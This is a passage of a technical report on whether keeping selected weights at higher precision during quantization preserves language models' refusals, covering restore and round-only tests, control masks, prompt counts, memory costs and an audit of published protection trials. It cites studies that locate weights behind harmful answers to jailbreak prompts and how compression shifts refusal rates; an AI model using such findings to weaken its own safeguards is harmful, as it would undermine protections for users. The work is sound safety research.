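A sensitivity score or a traced mechanism only suggests which weights to protect. To find out whether rounding those weights changes refusal, bias or confidence, a developer has to compare the model's replies with the weights rounded and with them restored. The developer can do this in a copy of the model that stores the rounded values as ordinary 16-bit numbers, switching any weight between its original and rounded value. Kaya made such copies of two 4-bit builds, and they chose the same first token as the real builds on at least 99.5% of prompts.

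### Restoring and rounding the marked weights

The restore test starts from the compressed model and returns the marked weights to their original values. If the shift in behaviour disappears, protecting those weights is enough to prevent it. The round-only test starts from the original model and rounds only the marked weights. If the shift appears, the rounding errors in those weights are enough to cause it.

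One test is not enough, because a reply changes only when the combined error crosses a threshold, so the effects of errors on the refusal rate don't add up. If they did, and the marked weights caused four points of a six-point shift, restoring those weights would leave two points and rounding only them would produce four. Suppose a model refuses a request because the first token of a refusal has a logit 0.3 higher than the first token of a compliant reply. The table shows how much the errors in each group of weights reduce this gap. In every row the two reductions add up to more than 0.3, so the fully rounded model complies.

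| Push from marked weights | Push from other weights | Marked weights restored | Only marked weights rounded | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | refuses | answers | The marked weights cause the damage |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | refuses | refuses | Protection works, but protecting the other weights would too |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | answers | answers | The marked weights do damage, but protecting them isn't enough |
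| 0 | 0.4 | answers | refuses | The mask contains the wrong weights |

Xu and colleagues' experiments with the key-value cache amount to both tests. In Mistral-7B, rounding only the keys caused most of the damage that came from rounding both keys and values. But protecting the keys would have prevented less than half of that damage, because rounding only the values also caused a lot of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two tests agree because nearly all the damage came from the keys.

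Restoring a weight can also change how the other weights in its group are rounded. In the earlier group with an outlier of 4.20, removing the outlier before rounding cuts the step from 0.30 to 0.027, so the other three weights are stored far more precisely. If refusal then recovers, that added precision may be the reason. Keeping the old scales isolates the effect of the marked weights, while recomputing the scales better shows how a finished build would behave. GPTQ has to be rerun with the marked weights exempt, because the original run adjusted other weights to offset errors that the restore test removes.

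### Location and intervention

Evidence about where a model stores something is a poor substitute for these tests. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the clean activations a few layers at a time to see where the right answer returns. For a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then tried to overwrite the facts at nine layers with ROME, a method that edits one MLP matrix.

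Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain, so the tests with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, are also important. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

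A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a method that makes a model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best separate true answers from false ones. With the method's standard edit, the chosen heads did much better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. Five of 24 randomly picked heads, each edited alone, matched the result of fine-tuning all the heads.

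This criticism applies less to compression, because nobody trains rounding errors to produce a particular behaviour. But a developer who tries twenty masks and keeps the one that restores the most refusals is doing the same kind of search. The final test therefore needs new prompts, and any control masks should get the same amount of tuning.

### Control masks of equal size

Keeping any 3% of the weights exact removes some error, so a marked mask has to do better than random masks of the same size, which show the effect of extra precision alone. One random mask is too few, because Kaya's builds with random errors varied widely. If the marked mask were no better than random, it would beat all 19 of 19 random masks one time in 20, so doing so gives p = 0.05.

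A mask of the largest weights tests whether the score is just selecting for size, which SNIP and Wanda might do because both multiply by the weight's size. A same-layer mask picks weights at random, taking as many from each matrix as the marked mask does. If it works as well as the marked mask, only the choice of matrix matters, and storing whole matrices at higher precision would be simpler.

The recovery from the marked mask must be compared directly with the recovery from a random mask, because the first can be statistically significant and the second not, even when the difference between them is well within noise. Kaya made a direct comparison for rounding errors. The shift in the real 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B exceeded the average of the six random controls by 5.8 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 8.7.

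Published tests of safety weights use such controls unevenly. Wei and colleagues used random removal as a comparison when they deleted the weights least relevant to safety, but they compared their safety-critical weights only with weights picked by other methods. Qi and colleagues added noise to a random 1% of weights, which barely changed the harmful-answer rate.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful controls, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful replies. They scored weights with SNIP, keeping the sign to distinguish weights that support such replies from weights that suppress them, and excluded weights that matter for ordinary instructions. Setting 0.0005–0.001% of weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful answers to jailbreak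 prompts. The models kept most of their general ability but followed instructions less well. Zeroing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

This is good evidence that the chosen weights influence harmful answers, but they are probably the wrong weights to protect if the aim is to preserve refusals. Removing them made the models refuse more, even when asked harmless questions about personal finance. If rounding damaged them in a similar way, the compressed model would become more cautious. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, and a model that keeps only these weights doesn't work at all.

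### Masks built from different prompts

If a mask reflects how a model refuses, another sample of harmful requests should mark mostly the same weights. Two random masks that each cover 3% of the weights share 3% of their members. Researchers usually report intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard index), which divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in either. For two random masks that each cover a fraction f of the weights, the expected value is about

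f/(2 − f)

or 0.015 at 3%. For ten random masks, the share of weights common to all of them is practically zero.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, built masks from ten sets of 128 harmful requests paired with refusals. With SNIP and a 3% cutoff, the IoU of all ten masks in Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.33, so at least a third of the weights in every mask appear in all ten. They describe overlaps like this as low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. That is fair if one expects identical masks, but the overlap is far above chance.

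Overlap alone doesn't show that a mask has anything to do with refusal. Ranking weights only by size would produce the same mask from any text, giving an IoU of 1. Wanda's masks overlapped more than SNIP's (0.62 at the same cutoff), perhaps only because weight sizes and typical activations change little from one text to another. Refusal masks therefore need to be compared with a mask built from ordinary text using the same score.

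When Li and colleagues removed the top 3% of weights for ordinary instructions from the masks, the IoU fell to 0.22 for SNIP and 0.33 for Wanda. A drop that large means that at least a third of the weights shared by all ten SNIP masks, and nearly half of those shared by the Wanda masks, were also in the top 3% for ordinary instructions, compared with 3% expected by chance. Many of the shared weights therefore matter for general ability too.

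Drawing new samples from the same dataset can make a mask look more stable than it is. Li and colleagues also tested a method that marks whole rows or columns of a matrix, again after removing those important for ordinary instructions. In the Llama-3-8B test, nine of the ten sets of requests came from one source. When they added the sets one by one, the last set lowered the overlap by only 3.3% if it was one of these nine, but by 23.7% if it was the set from the other source. Topic seems to matter as well. SNIP and Wanda masks built from single categories, such as drugs or cybercrime, tended to overlap more when the requests were closer in meaning, though this rests on only ten pairs of categories per model.

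The study used mostly English data and left other languages to future work. A developer could test whether language matters by building a mask from the same requests in each language and checking whether these masks overlap less than masks from two English samples. If they do, a mask built only from English prompts may not protect refusals in other languages.

Masks with little overlap can work equally well if many weights carry the same signal, as the near-duplicate neurons found by Cavus and colleagues suggest. Building a mask from one kind of request and testing it on another is more informative than measuring overlap. Orgad and colleagues did this for harmful answers, excluding prompts that belonged to both kinds. When they removed the weights identified using malware requests, hate speech and instructions for physical harm also fell substantially.

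### Whether refusal has weights of its own

Because of the overlap with general ability, a refusal mask may not protect anything that a general one would miss. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in weight space that serve only safety. In five models, they found the main directions of the weight change produced by alignment or safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful replies and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. These partial updates improved mathematics more, and increased harmfulness more, than updates restricted to random directions. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, removing the main directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions.

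Ponkshe and colleagues also give the overlap expected by chance between two sets of directions, which is the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions. Wei and colleagues used the same measure to compare 100 safety directions with 100 general ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance would be 100/4,096, or 0.024.

The results of Ponkshe and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues are compatible, because a tiny share of scattered weights need not line up with a few main directions. Separation depends on the model and the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers were easier to separate from general ability in models with safety training than in their pretrained versions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, they found no separation after disabling refusal. The same method also failed to separate factual knowledge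 from other abilities.

Shared weights are still worth protecting, as the discussion of filtering explained. To test whether a search aimed at refusal adds anything, the developer can compare the refusal mask with a control mask of equal size chosen for general ability. If the control restores as many refusals, the developer can skip the refusal-specific search.

### How many prompts the tests need

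All these comparisons use paired prompts, so the number needed depends on the churn c and the shift d that the developer wants to detect, both written as fractions. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

n ≈ (1.96√c + 0.84√(c − d²))² / d²

With 10% churn and a five-point shift, this gives (0.620 + 0.263)²/0.0025, or about 310 prompts. The cost rises steeply for smaller shifts.

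| Shift to detect (points) | Prompts at 10% churn | Prompts at 18% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 560 |
| 3 | 870 | 1,570 |
| 2 | 1,960 | 3,530 |
| 1 | 7,850 | 14,130 |

The two columns roughly match the highest churn that Kaya found in the forced-start test at 8 and 4 bits. Measuring a mask's effect requires comparing the protected build with the unprotected one, and a short pilot run can estimate the churn between them. The improvement may be small. If a mask undid half of Qwen2.5-3B's 6.2-point shift, confirming the 3.1-point gain would take about 810 prompts at 10% churn.

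The usual test sets are smaller than this. At 10% churn, the smallest shift that can be reliably detected is about nine points with Wei and colleagues' 100 evaluation prompts, and about four with all 520 requests in AdvBench. Kaya had the same problem when checking the 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build. On 150 prompts, the copy shifted by 0.7 points and the real build by 4.7, and the interval for the difference was −9.3 to +1.3. On all 562 prompts, the shifts were 4.8 and 6.2 points.

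Testing several masks requires even more prompts. With ten comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by ten, detecting a five-point shift at 10% churn takes about 530 prompts instead of 310. Rewordings of one request don't count as separate prompts, since a model is likely to treat them alike. Kaya therefore calculated the intervals for SORRY-Bench, another refusal test, by grouping its prompts under their 120 underlying questions.

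To claim that protection has fully restored a build's original behaviour, a developer needs more than a non-significant difference, because a small enough test will nearly always produce one. Kaya counted two builds as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift was within five points of zero. If the builds have the same true refusal rate and churn is 10%, a test needs about 340 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With a two-point margin it needs about 2,140, so most refusal benchmarks are too small to confirm a complete recovery, though they can confirm a large one.

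## Calculating the memory cost of keeping weights at higher precision

Even a mask that restores every lost refusal may not be worth using, because the memory that the marked weights take up could instead be used to store every weight a little more precisely, which needs no scores, mask or special software.

### Storage for a given share of weights

If a share k of the weights stays at 16 bits and the others go to 4, the average is

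16k + 4(1 − k) = 4 + 12k

bits per weight, before scales, offsets and any record of which weights are marked. In a model with eight billion weights, each bit per weight takes exactly one gigabyte, so one column can give both figures.

| Share at 16 bits | Bits per weight, or GB for 8 billion weights | Compared with 8 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.12 | 3.88 GB smaller |
| 3% | 4.36 | 3.64 GB smaller |
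| 20% | 6.4 | 1.6 GB smaller |
| 40% | 8.8 | 0.8 GB larger |
| 60% | 11.2 | 3.2 GB larger |

The protected build takes as much memory as a uniform 8-bit build when one third of its weights are protected, and more when the share is higher. Scales don't change this threshold if both builds use the same groups, since they add the same amount to each.

A protected build has to improve on using 8 bits throughout, because 8-bit builds have kept refusals well. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly, though Marcuzzi and colleagues found slightly more bias in 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In their main trial, Al Hakim and colleagues kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, which by this formula takes 40% more memory than 8 bits throughout.

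The marked weights can also be stored at 8 bits instead of 16. *WINDQuant* does this. With the other weights at 4 bits, the formula becomes 4 + 4k, so protecting 3% adds 0.12 bits per weight instead of 0.36. The protection is nearly as good, because 8 bits divide a group's range into 255 steps, compared with 15 at 4 bits. In the first worked example, with weights from −0.30 to 0.45, the largest possible error would fall from 0.025 to about 0.0015.

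### Recording which weights are marked

The software also needs a record of which weights are marked. The simplest record is a mask with one bit per weight, which takes 1 GB for eight billion weights. If the mask marks 3% of the weights, that is almost three times the memory used by the extra precision.

A more compact code can use the fact that marked weights are rare. If they are scattered at random, the best possible code needs

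H(k) = −k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k)

bits per weight. At 3% this is 0.19, or about 6.5 bits for each marked weight. *WINDQuant*'s storage formula leaves positions out, although for 3% of weights at 8 bits even this best case would cost more than the added precision.

Practical formats use more memory than the minimum. *SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) keeps about 1% of the weights at 16 bits in a separate list. Each entry also holds a 16-bit column number, and each row has a running count, so a listed weight takes slightly over 32 bits. SpQR also leaves the weight's low-bit code in place, because removing it would complicate memory access on a graphics processor (GPU). With 4-bit codes, the average is about 4 + 32k bits per weight, where k is the fraction of weights in the list.

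| Share at 16 bits | Positions free | Plain mask | SpQR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.12 | 5.12 | 4.32 |
| 3% | 4.36 | 5.36 | 4.96 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 9.8 | 16.8 |

Storing the positions of the protected weights as a list takes less memory than a plain mask when less than 5% of the weights are protected. Without counting positions, keeping 33% of the weights at higher precision takes as much memory as storing the whole model at 8 bits. Counting positions lowers that share to 25% with the mask and 12.5% with the list. If the list covered 40% of the weights, the compressed model would be larger than the uncompressed one.

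### How much damage a mask has to remove

Builds with 5 or 6 bits throughout are also competitors. If the rounding errors have independent random signs, the typical size of the change in behaviour, Δb ≈ Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ, depends on the sum

Σᵢ gᵢ²eᵢ²

Adding one bit to every weight halves the errors, which cuts this sum of squares by 75%. A mask removes only the share that comes from the marked weights. For a masked build to match a 5-bit build of the same size, those weights must therefore account for at least 75% of the sum.

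| Uniform build to match | Share that the same memory protects, positions free | Same, with SpQR's list | Part of the sum the mask must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 8.3% | 3.1% | 75% |
| 6 bits | 16.7% | 6.3% | 94% |
| 8 bits | 33.3% | 12.5% | 99.6% |

Protecting weights therefore makes most sense when the memory budget is only slightly above 4 bits per weight. With a larger budget, protecting selected weights would have to prevent nearly all the compression damage to match a model that stores every weight at the same precision.

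The SpQR paper reports that in some cases 1% of the weights caused over 75% of the total quantization error. Protecting that 1% would reduce the error as much as adding a bit to every weight, and in SpQR's format it would take about a third as much extra memory. To check whether damage to refusal is similarly concentrated, a developer can square each weight's rounding-aware score and find what share of the total comes from weights in the mask. The result describes an average over many possible sets of errors, and a particular build can do better or worse, so it can't replace the paired test.

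### LLM.int8(), SpQR and AWQ

LLM.int8() was an early demonstration that keeping a few exceptions at higher precision can be enough to preserve perplexity. It keeps a feature dimension at 16 bits if an activation in it reaches a magnitude of 6. Models of up to 13 billion weights had at most seven such dimensions, so the additional memory was about 0.1%. Storing their positions takes almost no space because the exceptions are whole dimensions. In a 13-billion-weight model, 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 16.48 without the exceptions and left it at 12.45 with them.

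SpQR keeps scattered weights at higher precision and quantizes the rest. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.68 at 16 bits, 6.13 with GPTQ at 4 bits, and 5.73 with SpQR at 4.63 bits. The protected weights don't account for all of the improvement over GPTQ, because SpQR also uses very small groups, typically of 8 to 32 weights, and quantizes their scales to save space. In LLaMA-65B, small groups without any protected weights gave a perplexity of 3.74 at 3.63 bits, better than GPTQ's 3.83 at 4 bits. So a trial of protected weights needs a control that uses the same amount of memory for smaller groups. In Kaya's builds, going from groups of 64 to groups of 32 added half a bit per weight, which would be enough memory to store about 1.6% of the model's weights in SpQR's list of protected weights.

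SpQR adjusts the weights it keeps at 16 bits to offset rounding errors elsewhere in the matrix, and it may select a weight because it is useful for these corrections. This lowers the error on general text but could move a refusal weight away from the original value that the developer wanted to keep. To reuse SpQR for refusal, the developer would have to supply a different list of weights and exempt them from the adjustment.

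While developing AWQ, Lin and colleagues found that keeping 0.1% of the channels at 16 bits cut the perplexity of the 3-bit OPT-6.7B from 23.54 to 11.58, with no noticeable increase in size. They rejected this mixed storage because two number formats in one matrix would make the software difficult to write and inefficient on the hardware. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of energy use in quantized models, gives the same reason for AWQ's design.

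Their alternative was AWQ's rescaling of important channels. If s is the scaling factor, Δ the group's step before scaling and Δ′ the step afterwards, the channel's error changes by a factor of

(Δ′/Δ) × (1/s)

In OPT-6.7B, scaling the important channels by s = 2 reduced their rounding error to an average of 0.52 of its original size, about the same gain as one extra bit, with no extra storage. Perplexity fell to 11.92. A factor of 4 reduced the error in these channels further, to 0.30 of its original size, but perplexity was worse, at 12.36, because the scaled weights increased the rounding step in 21% of cases and their neighbours were rounded more coarsely. AWQ, which chooses a separate factor for each channel, reached 11.39, the same as keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits.

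Rescaling applies to whole channels. It could protect a behaviour with little extra memory if the marked weights were concentrated in a few channels, but if they were scattered, it would have to scale up nearly every channel, which would achieve nothing.

### Scattered weights and whole parts

Protecting a whole channel, matrix or layer removes the need to store each weight's position, but it also uses extra memory for unmarked weights. At 16 bits, each weight in the protected part takes 12 extra bits, compared with 32 for a weight in SpQR's list, so protecting the whole part uses less memory only if more than 37.5% of its weights are marked. At 8 bits, each weight takes 4 extra bits and the threshold falls to 12.5%.

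A random 3% mask is far from both figures in every channel. Protecting small groups doesn't help much, since about 86% of groups of 64 would contain at least one marked weight. In practice, marked weights cluster, at least for general error. In LLaMA-65B, SpQR's sensitive weights formed partial rows, columns and stripes 128 weights wide that matched attention heads. Yet individual weights varied greatly within the sensitive heads, and protecting scattered weights lowered perplexity faster than protecting whole rows or columns, even counting the memory needed to store their positions.

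For refusal, the choice depends on the mask. The table shows how much extra memory it would take to store parts of Llama-3.1-8B above 4 bits, calculated from the sizes of the model's matrices.

| Part | Share of weights | Extra memory at 8 bits | Extra memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 value matrices | 1.7% | 0.07 GB | 0.20 GB |
| One whole layer | 2.7% | 0.11 GB | 0.33 GB |
| Output matrix | 6.5% | 0.26 GB | 0.79 GB |
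| MLPs in eight layers | 17.5% | 0.70 GB | 2.11 GB |

The value matrices are small in this model because several attention heads share each set of values. Qi and colleagues found many of their highest-scoring refusal weights in value matrices, so keeping all of these matrices at 8 bits is an experiment that needs little extra memory. Protecting the MLPs of the middle layers, where they found most of the others, would take ten times as much.

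### What current software can run

When a chat model generates text for one user, it has to read its weights from memory for every token, which usually limits its speed. A smaller version of the model therefore runs faster if the processor can unpack the weights efficiently. With a uniform format, the processor can calculate where each weight's code is stored from the weight's position in the matrix. Keeping the higher-precision weights in a separate list requires a second, less regular multiplication.

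The SpQR paper measured how much this matters on an A100, a data-centre GPU. After a 1,024-token prompt, LLaMA-7B generated 46 tokens per second at 16 bits. The SpQR build generated 27 with PyTorch's standard routine for sparse matrices and 55 with a custom one. With the custom routine, SpQR builds ran 20–30% faster than the 16-bit versions across the models tested, although they were less than a third of the size. Lin and colleagues report that uniform 4-bit AWQ builds ran 3.2 to 3.3 times as fast as 16-bit models on desktop, laptop and mobile GPUs. The hardware and the 16-bit software differ, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much the list slows generation. SpQR's timings also date from 2023, and it would run faster if the two multiplications were merged, which its developers considered very difficult.

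Whole matrices are much easier to protect than single weights or channels. GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, can store each matrix at its own precision. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool describes an option, `--tensor-type`, that selects matrices by name and layer. One of its examples stores the key matrices of odd-numbered layers at 5 bits and the query matrices of even-numbered layers at 3 bits. Debian's manual page also lists an option that reads these choices from a file. A developer can turn a ranking of matrices into a working build with one command, but can't use these options to set the precision of single weights or channels.

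Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide says that a good mixture of precisions can greatly reduce quantization error for slightly more storage. That claim is about general error, and Kaya's recipe, which keeps some matrices at 6 bits, suggests that such a mixture can still leave a refusal shift unchanged.

The newer 4-bit floating-point formats are no better suited to scattered masks. MXFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which gives 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, Nvidia's variant, stores one for every 16 weights, which gives about 4.5 bits per weight. Neither format reserves space for higher-precision weights, so a developer would have to keep whole matrices in another format or store the protected weights in a separate list, which would have the same problems as in SpQR.

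The llama.cpp documentation gives sizes and speeds for Llama-3.1-8B, though not the hardware. The sizes below are converted from GiB to GB.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size (GB) | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.92 | 71.9 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.72 | 67.2 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.59 | 58.7 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.54 | 50.9 |
| 16-bit | 16.00 | 16.06 | 29.2 |

Going from Q4_K_M to Q5_K_M adds 0.8 GB and slows generation by about 7%, which is a modest tradeoff for avoiding a search for refusal weights. The 16-bit version was the fastest of the five at reading the prompt, where the model handles many tokens at once, so memory is less of a limit.

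### An 8-billion-weight model in 6 GB

Suppose a developer wants to run Llama-3.1-8B on a device with 6 GB available for weights, not counting the key-value cache. The model has 8.03 billion weights, so the limit is an average of 5.98 bits per weight. The table gives the main options. Unless it says otherwise, entries that aren't standard llama.cpp formats start from 4-bit weights in groups of 64, which take 4.50 bits each, including scales.

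| Option | Size (GB) | Within 6 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 4.92 | yes |
| 3% of weights at 16 bits, SpQR's list | 5.48 | yes |
| Q4_K_M with value matrices and eight middle MLPs at 8 bits | about 5.69 | yes |
| Q5_K_M | 5.72 | yes |
| Vocabulary matrices at 16 bits | 6.03 | no |
| 20% of weights at 16 bits, positions not counted | 6.93 | no |
| Q8_0 | 8.54 | no |

The vocabulary matrices, which are used to look up each token's vector and compute the logits, hold about 13% of this model's weights. A quantizer that works only on attention and MLP matrices leaves them at 16 bits, which puts the build over the limit before the developer has protected anything. Someone who plans to protect 3% of the weights should check this first, because it adds more than four times as much memory as protecting that 3% would, not counting the memory needed to store the protected weights' positions.

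The SpQR-style build can keep at most 4.6% of the weights at 16 bits, and a plain mask can keep at most 4.0%. Either would need software that can run it at a reasonable speed, so it is worth building only if a scattered mask has clearly beaten its same-layer control in the earlier tests.

It makes sense to test Q4_K_M unmodified first, since it caused no clear refusal shift in either of the two small models for which Kaya compared quantizers. If it loses refusals in this model, the developer can make the mixed build and Q5_K_M, which are almost the same size, and compare them on several hundred new prompts. Q5_K_M is the better choice unless the mixed build keeps more refusals without refusing more harmless requests. If the limit were 9 GB instead of 6, Q8_0 would fit and leave almost no damage for a mask to repair.

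## What happened when marked weights were protected

A developer with 6 GB for weights can keep about 4% of an eight-billion-weight model at 16 bits. The published trials protected far more. Al Hakim and colleagues kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits in their main trial and never fewer than 20%. Chen and colleagues protected 60% by default. Both groups conclude that protection restores safe behaviour, but extra precision alone can't easily explain several of their results.

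### An audit of five quantizers

Al Hakim and colleagues first measured the damage in the chat versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compressed them with GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, and with three methods that store weights and activations in 8 bits: LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant and FP8, a floating-point format.

Their refusal tests were Do-Not-Answer (939 requests that a model should decline), HEx-PHI (300 harmful requests) and MultiJail (315 unsafe prompts per language, here in English, Korean and Arabic). For each HEx-PHI request, they generated replies under 49 sampling settings and judged only the worst reply. They also used SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions. The table, calculated from their published scores, shows the average absolute difference, in points, between a build's six safety scores and the original model's.

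| Build | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| LLM.int8() | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| SmoothQuant | build failed | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| AWQ | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| GPTQ | 2.2 | 12.2 | 3.5 |

Apart from the failed build, the 8-bit builds stayed closer to their originals than the 4-bit ones. GPTQ's figure of 12.2 for Llama-3.1-8B comes mostly from SafetyBench, where the build's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. Its harmful-answer rate on Do-Not-Answer rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

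The SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B produced nonsense. On English MultiJail prompts, the judge model labelled 99.8% of its replies invalid, but the classifiers for Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI labelled every reply harmful. Xu and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a judge labelled broken text as refusals. Al Hakim and colleagues left this build out of their later analysis, but it is useful for checking the bias tests, because a test that can't detect a ruined model won't detect subtle damage either.

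The appendix also reports abstention on MBBQ, a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. GPTQ lowered the share of correct "unknown" answers to MBBQ's ambiguous questions in all twelve combinations of model and language, by between 0.2 and 10.0 points. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B in Spanish, from 68.1% to 58.1%. AWQ lowered the share in eight of the twelve. For the protected builds, the paper gives only MBBQ's bias scores, which don't show whether protection restored abstention.

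### What protection changed

Al Hakim and colleagues tested their method, Critical Weight Protection, by keeping the 60% of weights with the highest combined bias and safety scores at 16 bits and rounding the rest with AWQ. They computed the bias and safety scores from 128 examples each. They chose AWQ because they considered it one of the least stable methods, although GPTQ changed the safety scores more in all three models. Each cell below gives percentages for the original model, the plain AWQ version and the protected version, in that order.

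| Test | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, harmful answers | 5.4 / 8.0 / 6.6 | 6.1 / 6.0 / 4.3 | 3.2 / 3.6 / 3.3 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful answers | 9.3 / 8.7 / 9.3 | 9.7 / 9.0 / 7.3 | 12.7 / 14.0 / 10.0 |
| MultiJail English, safe replies | 92.9 / 93.7 / 92.5 | 83.3 / 80.6 / 90.3 | 87.1 / 87.7 / 88.6 |
| MultiJail Korean, safe replies | 50.9 / 45.3 / 54.5 | 15.2 / 9.6 / 66.1 | 81.3 / 80.2 / 90.1 |
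| MultiJail Arabic, safe replies | 57.1 / 56.0 / 62.4 | 31.9 / 24.7 / 89.1 | 81.4 / 77.6 / 89.1 |

Gemma-7B's result on Do-Not-Answer looks most like successful protection. AWQ raised the harmful-answer rate by 2.6 points, and protection lowered it by 1.4 points. That reduction is small relative to the variation between runs, though, since the AWQ build's rate had a standard deviation of 1.0 across three runs.

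Plain AWQ had hardly changed the other English results, so there was little for protection to repair. HEx-PHI is also small, so each request changes the score by a third of a percentage point. With protection, Llama-3.1-8B gave five fewer harmful answers than with plain AWQ, Qwen2.5-7B gave twelve fewer, and Gemma-7B gave two more. Even the difference of twelve is within the margin of error if one treats the plain and protected builds as separate samples.

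If protection preserves behaviour, a protected build should be closer to its original than an unprotected one. On the audit's measure, the protected builds differed from their originals by 1.8 points for Gemma-7B, 20.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Plain AWQ builds were as close for Gemma and much closer for the other two. Most of the change was towards safer replies, which a developer might welcome, but it doesn't follow from the reasoning behind the method.

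None of these tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. The closest is AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares replies to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older model. The protected Llama-3.1-8B won 74.4% of comparisons and the original model won 66.8%, so the protected model probably wasn't refusing everything.

However, plain AWQ also beat the original on AlpacaEval, by 5.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 5.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, slightly more than chance would easily explain. As with Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, the cause may be a different prompt format or different software, which could also have affected the safety scores.

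In a supplementary test with GPTQ on Qwen2.5-7B, protection seems to have come closer to preserving the original model's performance. SafetyBench accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.1% when the model was quantized without protection, but was 80.7% with it. SafetyBench has over 11,000 questions, so that recovery is well beyond sampling error. However, Kharinaev and colleagues showed that SafetyBench doesn't measure refusal. On HEx-PHI, protection reduced the number of harmful answers by four across 300 requests.

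### The jump in Korean and Arabic

The strangest result is in Korean, where Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies 15.2% of the time at full precision, 9.6% under AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In Arabic, the share was 31.9% for the original and 89.1% for the protected build. The judge model could also label a reply invalid if it wasn't natural language or had nothing to do with the request.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Invalid (%) |
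|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, original | 15.2 | 26.3 | 58.1 |
| Korean, AWQ | 9.6 | 22.4 | 67.6 |
| Korean, protected | 66.1 | not reported | at most 33.9 |
| Arabic, original | 31.9 | 21.4 | 46.0 |
| Arabic, AWQ | 24.7 | 11.1 | 63.8 |
| Arabic, protected | 89.1 | not reported | at most 10.9 |

AWQ reduced unsafe replies in both languages. The share of safe replies also fell, mainly because the model became less able to write relevant replies, so more of its text was invalid. Among valid replies in Arabic, the safe share rose from 60% to 69%.

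The paper doesn't give the protected build's invalid rate, but the build's share of safe replies sets an upper limit on it. The protected build gave fewer invalid replies than the original, by at least 24 percentage points in Korean and at least 35 in Arabic. Keeping weights exact can't explain this, because the protected build differs from the original only by the rounding errors in the unprotected 40% of the weights. If both ran under the same conditions, those errors alone must have made the model much better at writing Korean and Arabic.

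A difference between the runs is a more likely explanation. For example, a changed prompt format could have made the protected build answer in English, and a short English refusal to a Korean request would probably count as safe. All three protected models gave more safe replies than their originals in both Korean and Arabic, which suggests a common cause. The original's invalid rate in Korean also had a standard deviation of 13 points across three runs. Rerunning all the builds with identical settings and recording the language of each reply would show how much of the gain is real.

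The paper also leaves unclear what the safety mask selects. It describes the safety loss only as cross-entropy on AdvBench, without saying whether the target text is a refusal or a complying reply. AdvBench pairs harmful requests with complying replies, and if those were the targets, the score would give the most weight to the firmest refusals, as explained earlier. The paper also gives no memory or speed figures for the protected builds, although it says the method retains efficiency.

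### Bias tests with little to detect

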